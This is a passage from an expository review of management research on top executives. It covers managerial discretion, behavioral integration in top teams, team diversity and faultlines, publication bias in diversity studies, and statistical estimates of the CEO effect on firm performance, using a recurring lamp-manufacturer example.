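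Expert ratings avoid the worst of this problem but may not avoid it entirely. An academic rating the software industry may think of famous founders and their very different companies, and so also infer discretion from its effects. Wangrow and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, only four of which investigated what produces discretion. Most of the others took industry statistics or other indicators from the 1987 list without checking that they were valid.

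### Room that executives overlook or make

Discretion also depends on the executive. Suppose two lamp makers have identical loan agreements that allow them to spend up to $500,000 a year on new models. One chief executive assumes the bank would object to any new model and never reads the clause. The other spends the $500,000, then persuades the bank to double the limit. Both began with the same constraints, but a researcher who judged discretion by their actions would conclude that one bank was much stricter.

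People with an internal locus of control believe they control events, while people with an external one believe luck or other people do. Carpenter and Golden (1997) had business students run a simulated food company, and those with a more external locus of control thought they had less discretion. In situations meant to allow little discretion, students' beliefs about their own discretion also affected how much power others thought they had. So believing that one has discretion may help to create it, at least among students.

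In a 1982 study based on interviews at 33 firms, Miller, Kets de Vries and Toulouse found that firms innovated more and took more risks when their leaders had a more internal locus of control, meaning a stronger belief that they control what happens to them. In the large firms, this belief was related only to how proactive the firm was, perhaps because large firms constrain even confident leaders. But we can't be sure that the belief came first, because an executive whose last few products sold well has good reason to feel in control.

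Executives can also undo formal constraints on their discretion. Westphal (1998) described chief executives who responded to a more independent board by flattering and persuading its members, and so kept their influence. A measure based on the number of independent directors would show a loss of discretion in such cases, even though little had changed.

Treating executives' own traits as a source of discretion makes the theory harder to test. If a bold chief executive changes the strategy and a timid one doesn't, a defender can say that boldness gave the first one more discretion. But discretion is supposed to determine how much an executive's outlook affects strategy, and boldness is part of that outlook, so the same trait would be both the cause and the condition under which it works. It would be cleaner to use "discretion" only for what the bank, the board and the law would allow, and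 to study separately what executives notice and attempt.

Even then, discretion wouldn't stay fixed. Wangrow and colleagues give the example of American airlines, whose executives could do little except try to avoid bankruptcy in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Most researchers nevertheless treat discretion as constant. Executives also change how much discretion their successors will have. If the lamp maker's production specialist borrows to buy the automatic line, the firm's preference for long runs may reflect her outlook for years after she leaves.

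## Whether top executive groups work as teams

Studies of discretion and experience often describe a firm's executives by an average, such as the team's mean tenure. An average makes sense if the executives make decisions together. Hambrick, who had proposed upper echelons theory with Mason in 1984, questioned in 1994 whether most of them do. He thought many top groups shouldn't be called teams, because each member runs one part of the firm and deals mainly with the chief executive. He later called such executives semiautonomous "barons", as Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2023) note in *Fast and High-Quality Decision-Making*.

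Suppose the lamp maker's chief executive has five senior managers. The group has five working relationships if she only meets them one at a time and fifteen if all six people work with one another, but the organization chart looks the same in both cases.

Hambrick calls what the barons lack **behavioral integration**. Heavey, Simsek and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Integration at 30*, quote his definition, the degree to which the group "engages in mutual and collective interaction". Its three parts are exchanging plenty of useful information, collaborating, and making decisions jointly. If the lamp maker had it, the head of sales would warn production about a large hospital order before it arrived, production would change its schedule to help, and all the heads would settle the year's spending together. The executives needn't like each other, because behavioral integration differs from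 what researchers call social integration. Executives who play golf together every Sunday but never discuss the budget are socially integrated but have very little behavioral integration.

### How to measure integration, and what predicts it

Simsek, Veiga and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling the Multilevel Determinants of Top Management Team Behavioral Integration*, developed a questionnaire with data from 402 firms. Its nine statements cover the three parts of behavioral integration, including whether executives switch responsibilities to help each other. When Ling, Simsek and colleagues (2008) used it in *Transformational Leadership's Role in Promoting Corporate Entrepreneurship*, every member of the top team, including the chief executive, rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The team's score was the average of these ratings.

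An average can hide a split, so researchers first check whether the members agree. For a single statement on a five-point scale, the usual index is

r = 1 − s² / 2,

where s² is the variance of the answers and 2 is the variance to expect if people picked the five answers at random. Say that the lamp maker's heads of production and sales both answer 4 and the head of finance answers 2. The average of 3.3 suggests a moderately integrated team. But s² is 1.33, so r is only 0.33, well below the customary minimum of 0.70. Perhaps production and sales work closely together and leave finance out. In Ling and colleagues' 152 firms the index, in a version for several statements, averaged 0.80, so executives mostly agreed about how integrated their own team was.

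Simsek and colleagues looked for predictors of integration in the chief executive, the team and the firm. One predictor was how far the chief executive puts the group's interests before individual ones. Each level explained some of the differences in integration between teams, and all three together explained the most. This last result is unsurprising, because adding predictors can't reduce the share of variation explained in the same data.

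Outsiders can't easily tell from a firm's records whether its executives work together. In Ling and colleagues' data, only 19% of the variation in integration was accounted for by background factors, including firm size, team size, tenure, differences in education and career, and past performance.

### Better decisions, according to the people who made them

In *Top management team behavioral integration, decision quality, and organizational decline*, Carmeli and Schaubroeck (2006) surveyed 116 top teams. Teams that reported more behavioral integration made better strategic decisions, and their organizations showed fewer signs of decline.

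Shepherd and colleagues asked two senior managers at each of 117 British firms, with 50 to 500 employees, about one recent strategic decision, such as an acquisition or a product launch. Managers whose teams were one standard deviation more integrated rated the decision 0.20 standard deviations better and 0.33 faster, after allowing for the firm's size, time pressure and other factors. The greater speed is surprising because Hambrick had warned that integration "can impede speed, diffuse responsibility, and waste managerial resources". Shepherd and colleagues think executives who are in touch all day by message no longer have to wait for a meeting.

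These effects are fairly small. Integration explained an additional 4% of the variation in decision quality and 8% in speed, and careful gathering and analysis of information had more than twice as large an effect on quality (0.45). Integration mattered more for quality when managers were unsure what to do. In poorly integrated teams, greater uncertainty went with worse decisions, while in highly integrated ones it made little difference. This pattern shows only that integration helped on average under high uncertainty, whereas Shepherd and colleagues had predicted that it would be *necessary* for good decisions. They found no such pattern for speed.

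A bigger problem is that the same two managers rated both the team and the decision, and they already knew how the decision had turned out. If the lamp maker's first dimmable lamp sells well, its executives will probably remember their meetings as frank and cooperative, but if it fails, each may remember what the others kept quiet about. Averaging the two managers' answers doesn't remove this bias. Comparing one manager's rating of the team with the other's rating of the decision would stop a generous rater from inflating both, but both managers would still know how the lamp had sold.

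Ling and colleagues also had executives rate both their team and their firm's entrepreneurship, but they checked the entrepreneurship ratings against recorded sales growth. The correlation was 0.27, which supports the ratings only weakly. In *Ambidexterity in SBUs*, Halevi, Carmeli and Brueller (2015) surveyed 883 employees as well as 245 executives in 101 business units. They linked integration to a unit's ability to make good use of what it already does while exploring new things, though how much the top team could contribute depended on how fast the environment was changing.

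### A test with performance from company records

*Top Management Team Demography and Process* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 1994) is the best-known early study of top teams at work. It covered 53 American technology firms, most of them small, and took performance data from company records. Each chief executive named the firm's "real" top team, and 22% of the people named were not officers of the company.

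They wanted to know whether a team's demography, meaning its size, tenure and mix of backgrounds, is enough to predict performance. Pfeffer had argued in 1983 that it is. In his view, measures of what goes on inside a team explain little, and a researcher who starts looking for the steps in between will never finish, because there is always another step. Smith and colleagues compared three possibilities:

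1. Demography predicts performance, and process adds nothing.
2. Demography and process each contribute separately.
3. Demography matters only because it affects process.

They measured process by how often and how informally the executives communicated, and by how socially integrated they were. The questions on social integration were mostly about getting along, but one was about whether everyone's input goes into important decisions, so the measure overlaps with Hambrick's concept.

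| Share of variation explained | Return on investment | Sales growth |
|---|---|---|
| Firm size, past returns and industry conditions | 11% | 12% |
| Added by demography | 33% | 12% (not significant) |
| Added by process | 12% | 19% |

Adding process improved the prediction of performance in both columns, which counts against Pfeffer. But the third possibility, that demography affects performance only through process, failed too, because demography still predicted performance after process was in the equation. Teams whose executives differed more in how long they had worked in the firm and the industry communicated less informally (−0.41). Informal communication went with social integration (0.42), which went with higher returns (0.23). Multiplied together, these steps give an effect of about −0.04. The direct effect was −0.26, so most of the link depended on something that Smith and colleagues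 hadn't measured. Lawrence's complaint about unexplained links between background and outcomes therefore applies to this study too, although it tried to explain them.

Teams that met, wrote and phoned more often had lower returns and slower growth. Smith and colleagues suggest that frequent meetings may be a sign of conflict, and that people who work well together need fewer. If so, counting meetings is a bad way to measure the exchange of information.

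The sample of 53 firms is small for an analysis with twelve predictors. Even twelve random predictors would explain about 23% of the variation on average. Return on investment was also erratic, averaging 49% with a standard deviation of 277 percentage points, so a few firms with very little equity could have produced much of the result. Smith and colleagues controlled for the previous year's return, but a good current year could still have put the executives in a better mood when they filled in the questionnaire.

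### Watching executives answer questions

More recent research observes executives instead of asking them. *Executive Cooperativeness*, by Wei Cai and three colleagues, uses transcripts of the quarterly conference calls in which investment analysts question the management of listed companies. An algorithm searches for executives who answer a question and then invite a colleague, by name, to add something. According to Columbia Business School's *What Earnings Calls Reveal About Executive Leadership*, the researchers analyzed 78,512 calls from 2010 to 2020. In about a million cases at least two people responded to a question, and the algorithm found roughly 130,000 invitations.

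Executives who invited colleagues more often were more likely to become chief executive, except in firms that put very little emphasis on teamwork. When a firm appointed a chief executive who was more cooperative than the last one, its shares beat their expected return by an average of 0.6 percentage points over three days. The rest of the team also became more cooperative the following year. This fits Simsek and colleagues' finding that integration depends partly on the chief executive, although Cai stresses that the results are correlations. A board that wants more teamwork might choose a cooperative chief executive and press the other executives to cooperate.

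*Inclusive Managers* (2021), which applies the same method to 10,673 managers, reports that the median manager didn't call on a colleague at all in a year. Chief executives did so more than others. The low overall rate fits Hambrick's barons, but the measure can't show whether executives work as a team, because a chief executive would also pass questions to the relevant department heads in a group of barons. It would be stronger evidence of teamwork if the head of sales often brought in the head of production.

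Executives on these calls also know that investors are listening and may have agreed beforehand who will discuss each topic. *The Anatomy of Earnings Conference Calls* (2026), a review of 207 articles, finds that researchers make different assumptions about how to interpret the calls.

### One set of priorities or several

Integration affects whether a firm's revealed goals form a single set of priorities. Suppose the lamp maker's chief executive sees her department heads one at a time and gives each a third of the $4 million. Production makes a down payment on the automatic line. Sales orders tools for five new models that the line can't make. Finance puts its share in the bank. Each department acts consistently, but their choices don't fit together, so an observer couldn't predict whether the firm will accept an order for 300 red lamps without knowing which department will handle it. Hambrick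 (1997), in *Corporate coherence and the top management team*, warned that a company run as a "loose amalgamation of business units" is at a crippling disadvantage.

Department heads who work independently can still produce consistent choices as a group if the chief executive controls the budget and makes the decision herself. The firm would then follow her ranking of the three plans, so a researcher should study her career rather than the team's average background. If she divides the budget among the departments, the researcher should instead match each head's background to that head's department.

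Executives who decide jointly may misunderstand each other or want different things. Shepherd and colleagues repeat a story about a car parts maker whose managers all talked about "profit", by which the sales staff meant gross margin, the production staff operating margin, and the finance staff free cash flow. An integrated team would probably discover this misunderstanding, and might also correct an inflated sales forecast. But the lamp maker's three heads voted in a circle because they ranked the plans differently, and they could continue to do so even if they were perfectly informed and courteous. Integration gives the firm a single ranking only if at least one head's ranking changes, or if the heads strike a bargain and keep to it the following year.

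The studies of integration don't show how often this happens. They measured decision quality, decision speed and firm performance, but not whether a firm's choices over several years fit one set of priorities. A researcher could check this by comparing how well past budgets predict the next one in integrated and fragmented teams.

### When a close team stops arguing

Hambrick never claimed that every top group should be integrated. He described executives who had to sit through long status reports from colleagues in charge of unrelated activities. If a lamp maker bought a garden furniture company, the two companies' heads of production might have little to decide together.

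The more serious objection is that closeness can suppress dissent. The psychologist Irving Janis called it groupthink when people keep their doubts to themselves to preserve the group's unity. Hambrick himself warned of excessive "like-mindedness and striving for unanimity" in top teams. According to Ling and colleagues, he argued that a behaviorally integrated team is less likely to fall into groupthink than a merely cohesive one because its members share so much information. Shepherd and colleagues add that emotional attachment creates the danger, whereas commitment to a common task protects against it. Janis also thought a cohesive group could decide well if its members expected criticism from each other.

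Part of this reply is true by definition, because a team whose members hide their doubts isn't sharing all its information and so isn't fully integrated. But the questionnaire may not detect this. Executives who have stopped arguing will probably all say that they share information and decide jointly, and because their answers match, the agreement index will also be high. Some of the teams with the best scores could therefore be ones whose members are afraid to object.

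Even a team that shares everything can be too considerate. The well-meaning leader in Levinthal and Pham's simulation was often slow to change strategy because some divisions would lose at first. An integrated team at the lamp maker might protect its store and export divisions for the same reason. The head of the hospital division would have forced the change in a more quarrelsome group, but in this one she might look at her colleagues' figures and let the matter drop.

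## Whether the make-up of top teams predicts strategy and performance

How readily a team argues may depend on how much its members differ. Researchers call the spread of a characteristic within a team its heterogeneity, or diversity. They have used both this spread and the team's average to predict a firm's strategy and performance.

Whether the make-up of a top team predicts strategy is a separate question from whether it predicts performance. Two lamp makers could follow different strategies, one moving into hospital lamps and the other into garden furniture, and both earn 8% on their capital. Executives could strongly influence a firm's goals without making it more profitable, so a study of profits can't settle whether they set those goals.

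### Putting a number on variety

For categories such as functional background, the usual measure is Blau's index,

B = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of the team in category i. Suppose the lamp maker's top team has two people from finance, one from sales and one from engineering. Its score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.625. This is the chance that two names drawn at random have different backgrounds, if the same name can come up twice. Four finance people would score 0, and four people with four different backgrounds would score 0.75.

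The index depends on whom the researcher counts. If the engineer runs a laboratory and rarely comes to meetings, a researcher might leave her out, and the index would drop to 0.444.

Researchers often measure diversity in numbers such as years of tenure by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. On this measure, three executives with 1, 3 and 5 years in the firm score more than four times as high as three with 11, 13 and 15 years, even though both groups are equally spread out. A researcher who finds that teams with diverse tenure change strategy more often may therefore partly be seeing the effect of being new.

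### Wider search, slower agreement

The case for variety is that people with different training know and overlook different things. Their errors can also partly cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. Suppose the heads of production, sales and finance forecast sales of 420,000, 540,000 and 480,000 lamps, and the firm sells 500,000. Their individual forecasts miss by about 47,000 on average, but the average of the three misses by only 20,000. Three finance people who share the same cautious assumption might forecast 420,000, 430,000 and 440,000, and averaging would hardly help them.

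Variety may hurt a team because people tend to trust and talk to others like themselves. A mixed team may therefore hold more information but share less of it, and take longer to reach decisions. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) note in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* that some difficulty in communicating may even help, because people have to spell out assumptions they would otherwise leave unexamined.

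These arguments imply opposite effects on strategy. A varied team should think of more alternatives to the present strategy but find it harder to adopt any of them. The effect on performance is even harder to predict because it also depends on whether the alternatives are any good.

### Who changes a firm's strategy

**Strategic change** is a shift in what a firm does, such as its diversification or its allocation of spending. In *Top Management Team Demography and Corporate Strategic Change*, Wiersema and Bantel (1992) treated the top team as the dominant coalition. They measured strategic change in a sample of Fortune 500 companies as the absolute change in each firm's level of diversification.

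Wiersema and Bantel's measure of absolute change does not distinguish diversifying from narrowing. For example, if Blau's formula is applied to the shares of sales from each product line, a firm that sells only lamps scores 0. If it buys a furniture maker that then brings in 30% of its sales, it scores 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. If it later sells the furniture maker, it goes back to 0. Both moves count as changes of 0.42. Wiersema and Bantel could therefore predict whether a firm would move but not in which direction, and an observer would need to know both to infer the firm's goals.

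They controlled for the firm's earlier performance, its size, the size of its top team and the structure of its industry. The firms most likely to change their diversification had top teams with:

- a lower average age
- less time in the firm
- more time together in the top team
- more education
- more academic training in the sciences
- a wider mix of educational specialties.

The two results about tenure can both hold, because time in the firm and time on the top team may have different effects. Five executives whom the lamp maker hired from outside six years ago have little attachment to its old models and have had six years to learn to make decisions together. Five people with thirty years in the firm, most of whom joined the top team last spring, are attached to the old models but have had little practice at deciding together. On this reading, the firms that changed had teams that were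 willing to consider something new and able to agree on it.

Only the last item on the list measures heterogeneity. The others are averages, so Wiersema and Bantel's study is better evidence that the kind of people in charge matters than that the mixture does. They found no effect of differences in tenure. Boeker (1997), in *Strategic change*, found that firms changed strategy more when tenure in their top teams was more diverse, and also when their chief executives and top teams had served for a long time. Finkelstein and Hambrick, however, had found that long-serving teams tend to stick to their strategies. These findings may conflict partly because "tenure" can mean years in the firm, in the team or in the present job. Boeker also found that the influence of managers' characteristics depended on whether the firm was performing poorly, so a sample with many troubled firms could give different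 results from one with few.

Wiersema and Bantel interpreted their results as suggesting that a team's way of thinking affects its readiness to change strategy. They inferred how teams think from their demographics, and as in similar studies, demographics may be a poor proxy and boards may have picked executives to suit a strategy.

### A failed replication and 118 samples

In *The Upper Echelons Perspective 40 Years Later*, Bergh, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) repeated a foundational study of upper echelons theory and could not reproduce its findings. However, their meta-analysis of 118 samples, with 33,337 firm-level relationships between the demographics of top teams and strategic change, supported much of the original framework.

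Bergh and colleagues reported their failed replication in a one-page conference abstract that doesn't name the original study, so the failure can't be counted as evidence against any particular result. The study may have been Wiersema and Bantel's, which is on exactly this subject.

The two findings are compatible, because a single study can be wrong, or right only about its own sample, even when the average of many studies shows an effect in the same direction. However, the abstract gives no effect sizes, and in a pool this large even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. If the samples agreed with one another, a correlation of 0.02 across 33,337 firms would easily pass the usual test, yet it would account for only 0.04% of the variation in strategic change. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence that a link exists, but not that the link is strong enough to predict what a particular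 firm will do.

Bergh and colleagues also found that the associations depended on how researchers measured the team and on the period they studied. The dependence on measurement is unsurprising, given how much the lamp maker's score changes when one engineer drops out. The dependence on period is more of a problem for such a general theory. If the links hold only in some decades, they partly depend on conditions in those decades, which might be how much discretion executives had or how closely a career in one department still shaped a person. Kecht and colleagues' finding that future chief executives now have more varied careers would fit the second explanation.

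### Does variety pay?

There is more published evidence on whether composition predicts profits, but the results are weaker. In *Top management teams, strategy and financial performance* (2006), Certo, Lester and colleagues pooled studies of how several characteristics of top teams relate to financial results. They found modest support for direct links, along with signs that the links depend on other conditions.

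Homberg and Bui's *Top Management Team Diversity* (2013) covered a later period and asked specifically about variety. They collected 263 estimates from 53 studies that leading management journals had published between 2000 and 2010. The estimates fell out like this:

| Type of diversity | Estimates | Significantly negative | Significantly positive | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional background | 93 | 20 | 29 | 44 |
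| Education | 72 | 8 | 13 | 51 |
| Tenure | 76 | 10 | 20 | 46 |
| Gender | 22 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

Of the 263 estimates, 102 were significant, 64 positive and 38 negative. If diversity had no effect and journals published every result, about 13 should have been significant by chance, roughly half in each direction. Either diversity helps some firms and harms others, or significant results were more likely to be published.

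The second possibility is publication bias. Reviewers and editors may prefer statistically significant findings, and researchers who expect this may never write up their nonsignificant ones. Homberg and Bui tested for this bias by examining how results varied with the studies' precision.

Each estimate has a standard error, which is larger when the study is small or its data are noisy. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-value, and researchers usually call a result significant when this is beyond about 2 in either direction. If diversity has a real effect, small and large studies should find about the same effect on average, so the large ones should have higher t-values. But if there is no real effect and journals accept only significant positive results, a small study has to report a big effect to get in, whereas a large study can get in with a small one. The published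 t-values will then be about equally high whatever the precision. With invented numbers:

| Standard error | Real effect of 0.2, everything published | No real effect, only positive t-values of 2 published |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (small study) | effect 0.2, t = 1 | effect 0.4, t = 2 |
| 0.10 | effect 0.2, t = 2 | effect 0.2, t = 2 |
| 0.05 (large study) | effect 0.2, t = 4 | effect 0.1, t = 2 |

The test fits a straight line to the published results,

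tᵢ = β₂ + β₃ × (1 / SEᵢ) + vᵢ,

where SEᵢ is the standard error of estimate i and vᵢ is random error. In the middle column of the table, the line passes through zero and its slope β₃ is 0.2, the real effect. In the right-hand column, the slope is zero and the constant β₂ is 2, which comes entirely from the selection.

Homberg and Bui's results were much closer to the right-hand column. Across all types of diversity, the constant was 0.80 and clearly different from zero, while the slope was −0.002 and not significant. Because several estimates often came from the same study, they repeated the test with one randomly chosen estimate per study. The constant was then 0.65, and the slope was again not significant.

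Homberg and Bui also split the estimates by outcome. For financial measures such as return on assets and stock returns, the constant was 0.88, with no significant slope. The remaining estimates, for outcomes such as how thoroughly a team made decisions and whether the firm reoriented its strategy, showed the same pattern, with a constant of 0.76. These results do not necessarily contradict Bergh and colleagues' finding that composition predicts strategic change, because Homberg and Bui mixed changes of strategy with the quality of decision making, which is closer to performance. They also left out averages such as a team's average age or level of education, which made up most of Wiersema and Bantel's findings.

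The test detects a lopsided literature, but publication bias is only one possible cause. Small studies might come from settings where diversity helps more, such as young firms with few routines. A slope near zero could also result from benefits in some firms offsetting harm in others. Homberg and Bui checked whether results varied with region, industry, firm size and whether a study allowed for an uncertain environment. They found some statistically significant differences, but these were very small. They concluded that their results neither supported nor refuted the theories behind the research.

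Wallrich and colleagues analysed teams of all kinds, using 2,638 estimates from 615 reports that they found by searching in 13 languages. The average correlations between diversity and performance were positive but all below 0.1, and the main results appeared robust to publication bias. At a correlation of 0.1, a team with above-average diversity has about a 53% chance of above-average performance, so a board that chose between two candidates for head of sales by their effect on the team's diversity would do little better than chance.

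The link was more positive for complex tasks and for tasks that need creativity. Top teams seldom do simple work, so this should favor them, and a 2015 Chinese-language meta-analysis summarized by Wallrich and colleagues did find a more positive link for executive teams. But a 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues found that differences in personality, values and culture had no link with team performance (−0.01) and went with more conflict (0.14) and worse cooperation (−0.13). The link with worse cooperation was stronger in executive teams. These results support the argument that variety slows agreement, though apparently not by enough to reduce performance overall.

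### When differences line up

An index that measures one characteristic at a time does not show how characteristics combine. Suppose the lamp maker has bought the garden furniture company, and the joint top team has two finance people and two engineers, with two of the four members from each company.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| From the lamp maker | Engineer, engineer | Engineer, finance |
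| From the furniture company | Finance, finance | Engineer, finance |

Both teams score 0.5 on Blau's index for functional background and 0.5 for company of origin. But in Team A, the people who differ in background also differ in company, so the team has an obvious place to split. In Team B, each engineer shares a company with a finance colleague and a background with the other engineer.

Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the term **faultline** in 1998 for a hypothetical line that may divide a group into subgroups based on one or more characteristics. One common measure of a faultline's strength is the largest share of the team's differences that any split into two subgroups can account for. A split by company accounts for all the differences in Team A, while no split accounts for more than half of those in Team B.

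*Upper Echelons Heterogeneity*, a review of 35 studies of faultlines in top teams and boards from 2005 to 2024, distinguishes faultlines based on age, gender or ethnicity from those based on education, career or tenure. It also identifies factional faultlines, which separate groups that existed before the team did, such as the two companies in a merger. Subgroups that form around a shared identity tend to weaken loyalty to the whole team, whereas subgroups that form around different knowledge may improve its decisions if they combine what they know.

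A faultline can also stay dormant if the differences line up but nobody thinks of the team as divided. An event can then activate it. Team A, for example, might work well for years until the firm has to close one of its two factories. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 168 studies, Thatcher and colleagues found that teams perform worse when members notice the division, because they quarrel more and make less use of each other's information.

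Evidence on top teams themselves is weaker. About 27% of the studies in that meta-analysis concerned top teams or boards, and the findings for these groups are inconsistent. Researchers mostly identify executives' faultlines from archival data, which can show that a team's differences line up but not whether its members have noticed. Experimenters can create a division that people are aware of, but usually not among executives of large companies. There are also at least ten ways to measure a faultline, and it isn't clear how much the results depend on which one is used.

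Almost all of this concerns how well a team works, but faultlines may matter just as much for the goals the firm appears to have. In Team A, the same two people are likely to oppose the same two others over the factory, the budget and the next acquisition. The more powerful pair would win repeatedly, and the firm's choices would look consistent. In Team B, the engineers might side together over a new machine, and the two lamp people over which factory to close. The majority could change with the issue, even though every member's preferences stayed the same. A researcher could check this against board minutes, but would have to record who took which side in each dispute, because no index of the team's make-up includes that information.

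## How much of firm performance is attributed to the CEO

Researchers who study the make-up of top teams have to guess which characteristics matter. They can avoid this by estimating the CEO effect, which is the share of variation in firm performance associated with who is chief executive. The estimate requires only a record of who held the job each year.

A CEO effect of 15% means that 15% of the variation in firm performance is attributed to differences between chief executives, not that chief executives produce 15% of profits. If every chief executive were equally good, the effect would be zero. A larger effect doesn't mean better chief executives, because those who do unusually badly add to it as much as those who do unusually well (Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2022, *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*).

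### Dividing up the variation

The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor started this research in 1972 with 167 American corporations and twenty years of results, from 1946 to 1965. Most later researchers have used some version of their procedure, variance decomposition:

1. Take each firm's result in each year, and add up the squared distances from the overall average. This is the total variation.
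2. Work out how much of it the averages for each calendar year explain, since some years are good for everybody.
3. Add the averages for each industry, and note how much more they explain.
4. Do the same with the averages for each firm.
5. Finally, add the average for each chief executive's time in office. The gain at this step is the CEO effect, and the rest is unexplained.

Suppose we have four years of return on assets for the lamp maker and one rival, each with two chief executives. (The figures are invented, and the example leaves out years and industries.)

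| | First chief executive | Second chief executive | Firm average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp maker | 3%, 5% | 7%, 9% | 6% |
| Rival | 9%, 11% | 11%, 9% | 10% |

The overall average is 8%, and the squared distances from it add up to 56. Both firm averages are 2 points from the overall average, which accounts for 8 × 2² = 32. The lamp maker's CEOs averaged 4% and 8%, each 2 points from their firm's average, which accounts for 4 × 2² = 16. The rival's two CEOs both averaged 10%, the same as their firm, so they add nothing. The remaining 8 comes from ordinary ups and downs. The firm effect is 57%, the CEO effect 29% and the unexplained part 14%.

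The order of the steps matters because a chief executive's average also reflects whatever is permanently good or bad about the firm. If we had entered the chief executives first, we would have attributed 86% to them. In real data on about 1,400 firms, *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) found a CEO effect of 18.0% with chief executives entered last and 52.8% with them entered first.

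Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, obtained a fairly typical result for 108 American firms:

| Source of variation in return on assets | Share |
|---|---|
| Year | 3.6% |
| Industry | 11.8% |
| Firm | 19.1% |
| CEO | 13.4% |
| Unexplained | 47.9% |

The shares add up to 95.8%. Crossland and Hambrick entered all the factors at once and set aside any variation that could be attributed to more than one of them, which presumably accounts for the other 4.2%. Another estimation method produced a CEO effect of 30.4% for the same firms, but that method doesn't account for chief executives belonging to particular firms and probably inflates the figure.

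Lieberson and O'Connor attributed 14.5% of the variation in return on sales to the chief executive, with a much larger effect in soaps and toiletries than in shipbuilding. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, recount how both sides of the argument about executives' influence have since used such figures. Pfeffer and Salancik thought the effects of industry and firm "dwarfed" that of the chief executive, whereas Hambrick took 10 to 20% as evidence of considerable influence. The comparison with the firm effect is a little unfair to executives. If a lamp maker has earned more than its rivals for twenty years because of a factory that a former chief executive built, the procedure attributes much of that advantage to the firm.

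### How noise turns into a CEO effect

Even if chief executives made no difference, their firms' average performance would still differ, because some chief executives would happen to serve in good years. Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested how large this chance effect is. He found a CEO effect of 17.7% in real data. He then replaced every firm's return on assets with random numbers, kept the same firms and chief executives, and repeated the analysis 100 times. The CEO effect still averaged 13.3%.

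The size of this false effect follows from counting. On average, k meaningless predictors explain a share k / (N − 1) of the variation in N random numbers. Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's exercise with 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 firms and 20,348 firm-years. Once the firm averages are in the model, a firm with three chief executives needs only two more predictors, because the third average follows from the other two. The number of extra predictors is therefore the number of chief executives minus the number of firms, and the expected false effect is

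(3,627 − 1,399) / (20,348 − 1) = 2,228 / 20,347 ≈ 11%.

Quigley and Graffin's simulation gave a false CEO effect of 11.0%. It also gave a false firm effect of 5.8%, as the same reasoning predicts. Fitza's figure was higher mainly because he included CEOs who served only one year, whose average is their single result and so fits it perfectly. When Quigley and Graffin also included these CEOs, their simulated effect rose to about 13.0%.

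The problem is worse for chief executives than for firms or industries because they don't stay long. Fitza told Carrier Management (2015) that the average tenure is only about four years, which may be too short for good and bad luck to even out.

Fitza subtracted the effect of chance from the measured CEO effect. Using 13.8%, the top of the range for his simulations, he concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance. He subtracted too much. In the random data, all the variation is noise, and the extra predictors absorb 11% of it. In Quigley and Graffin's real data, only a little over half of the variation looks like noise, so the extra predictors should absorb about 6% of the total. Subtracting 6 percentage points from their measured 18.0% leaves a CEO effect of about 12%.

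Adjusted R², the standard correction for the number of predictors, gives nearly the same answer. It reduced Quigley and Graffin's CEO effect to 13.0% in the real data and 0.0% in the random data. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates an effect of about zero if average performance differs between CEOs by no more than the year-to-year swings within each CEO's tenure would produce. This model estimated the effect at 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

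### When luck lasts

Fitza's random numbers were independent of each other, so one good year did not make another more likely. Real luck is often more persistent. If a hotel chain happens to choose the lamp maker as its supplier, the orders may continue for five years, and a chief executive who took over just before they began will look excellent for all five. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method one uses.

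Suppose luck moves a firm's return on assets by 6 points in a typical year (one standard deviation). If each year's luck is independent, a four-year average will typically be off by 3 points. If luck persists, so that consecutive years have a correlation of 0.7 that fades as the years get further apart, the average will typically be off by about 5 points. The multilevel model can't remove this extra error, because persistent luck makes the years within a tenure resemble each other, just as a good chief executive would.

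Quigley and Graffin acknowledge that they haven't accounted for luck that coincides with a CEO's tenure. One of their examples is the recall over faulty ignition switches that Mary Barra inherited when she became head of General Motors. But they think such luck should roughly cancel out over many CEOs, since it can hide a real difference between them as easily as create a false one.

That argument doesn't work if luck is unrelated to ability. With C for the chief executive's contribution and L for luck,

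Var(C + L) = Var(C) + Var(L),

so luck increases the measured spread on average. Take one chief executive who adds 2 points and one who costs 2, and let luck add or subtract 3 points from either. The four possible results are 5, −1, 1 and −5. Luck does make the good chief executive look mediocre in one case, but the average squared result rises from 4 to 13.

Fitza's 2014 estimate of the CEO effect was therefore probably too low, given the kind of noise he assumed. Quigley and Graffin's estimates are too high if much of firms' luck lasts for years, but we can't tell from profit figures alone how long it lasts.

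### Predicting results the model hasn't seen

These decompositions explain the same results that researchers used to calculate the averages. A stricter test is to set some results aside and see whether knowing who the chief executive is helps predict them.

Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, trained machine-learning models to predict firm performance, using data on 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Adding information about the chief executives to information about the firms did not substantially improve the models' predictions on new data. The results were consistent across close to 100 models, so the finding doesn't depend on one algorithm.

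This is strong evidence that a CEO effect of 15 or 20% doesn't measure how well a board could forecast profits from knowing who is in charge, but weaker evidence that chief executives don't matter. There were 1,779 chief executives at 1,245 firms, a difference of 534, so unless some people led several firms, at least 711 of the firms had only one. For those firms, the chief executive's name adds no information beyond the firm's name. And if the information about a firm includes its recent results, it already reflects much of what the current chief executive has done. For example, if a model includes the fact that the lamp maker earned 8% last year, it doesn't also need the name of the person who raised that figure from 4%.

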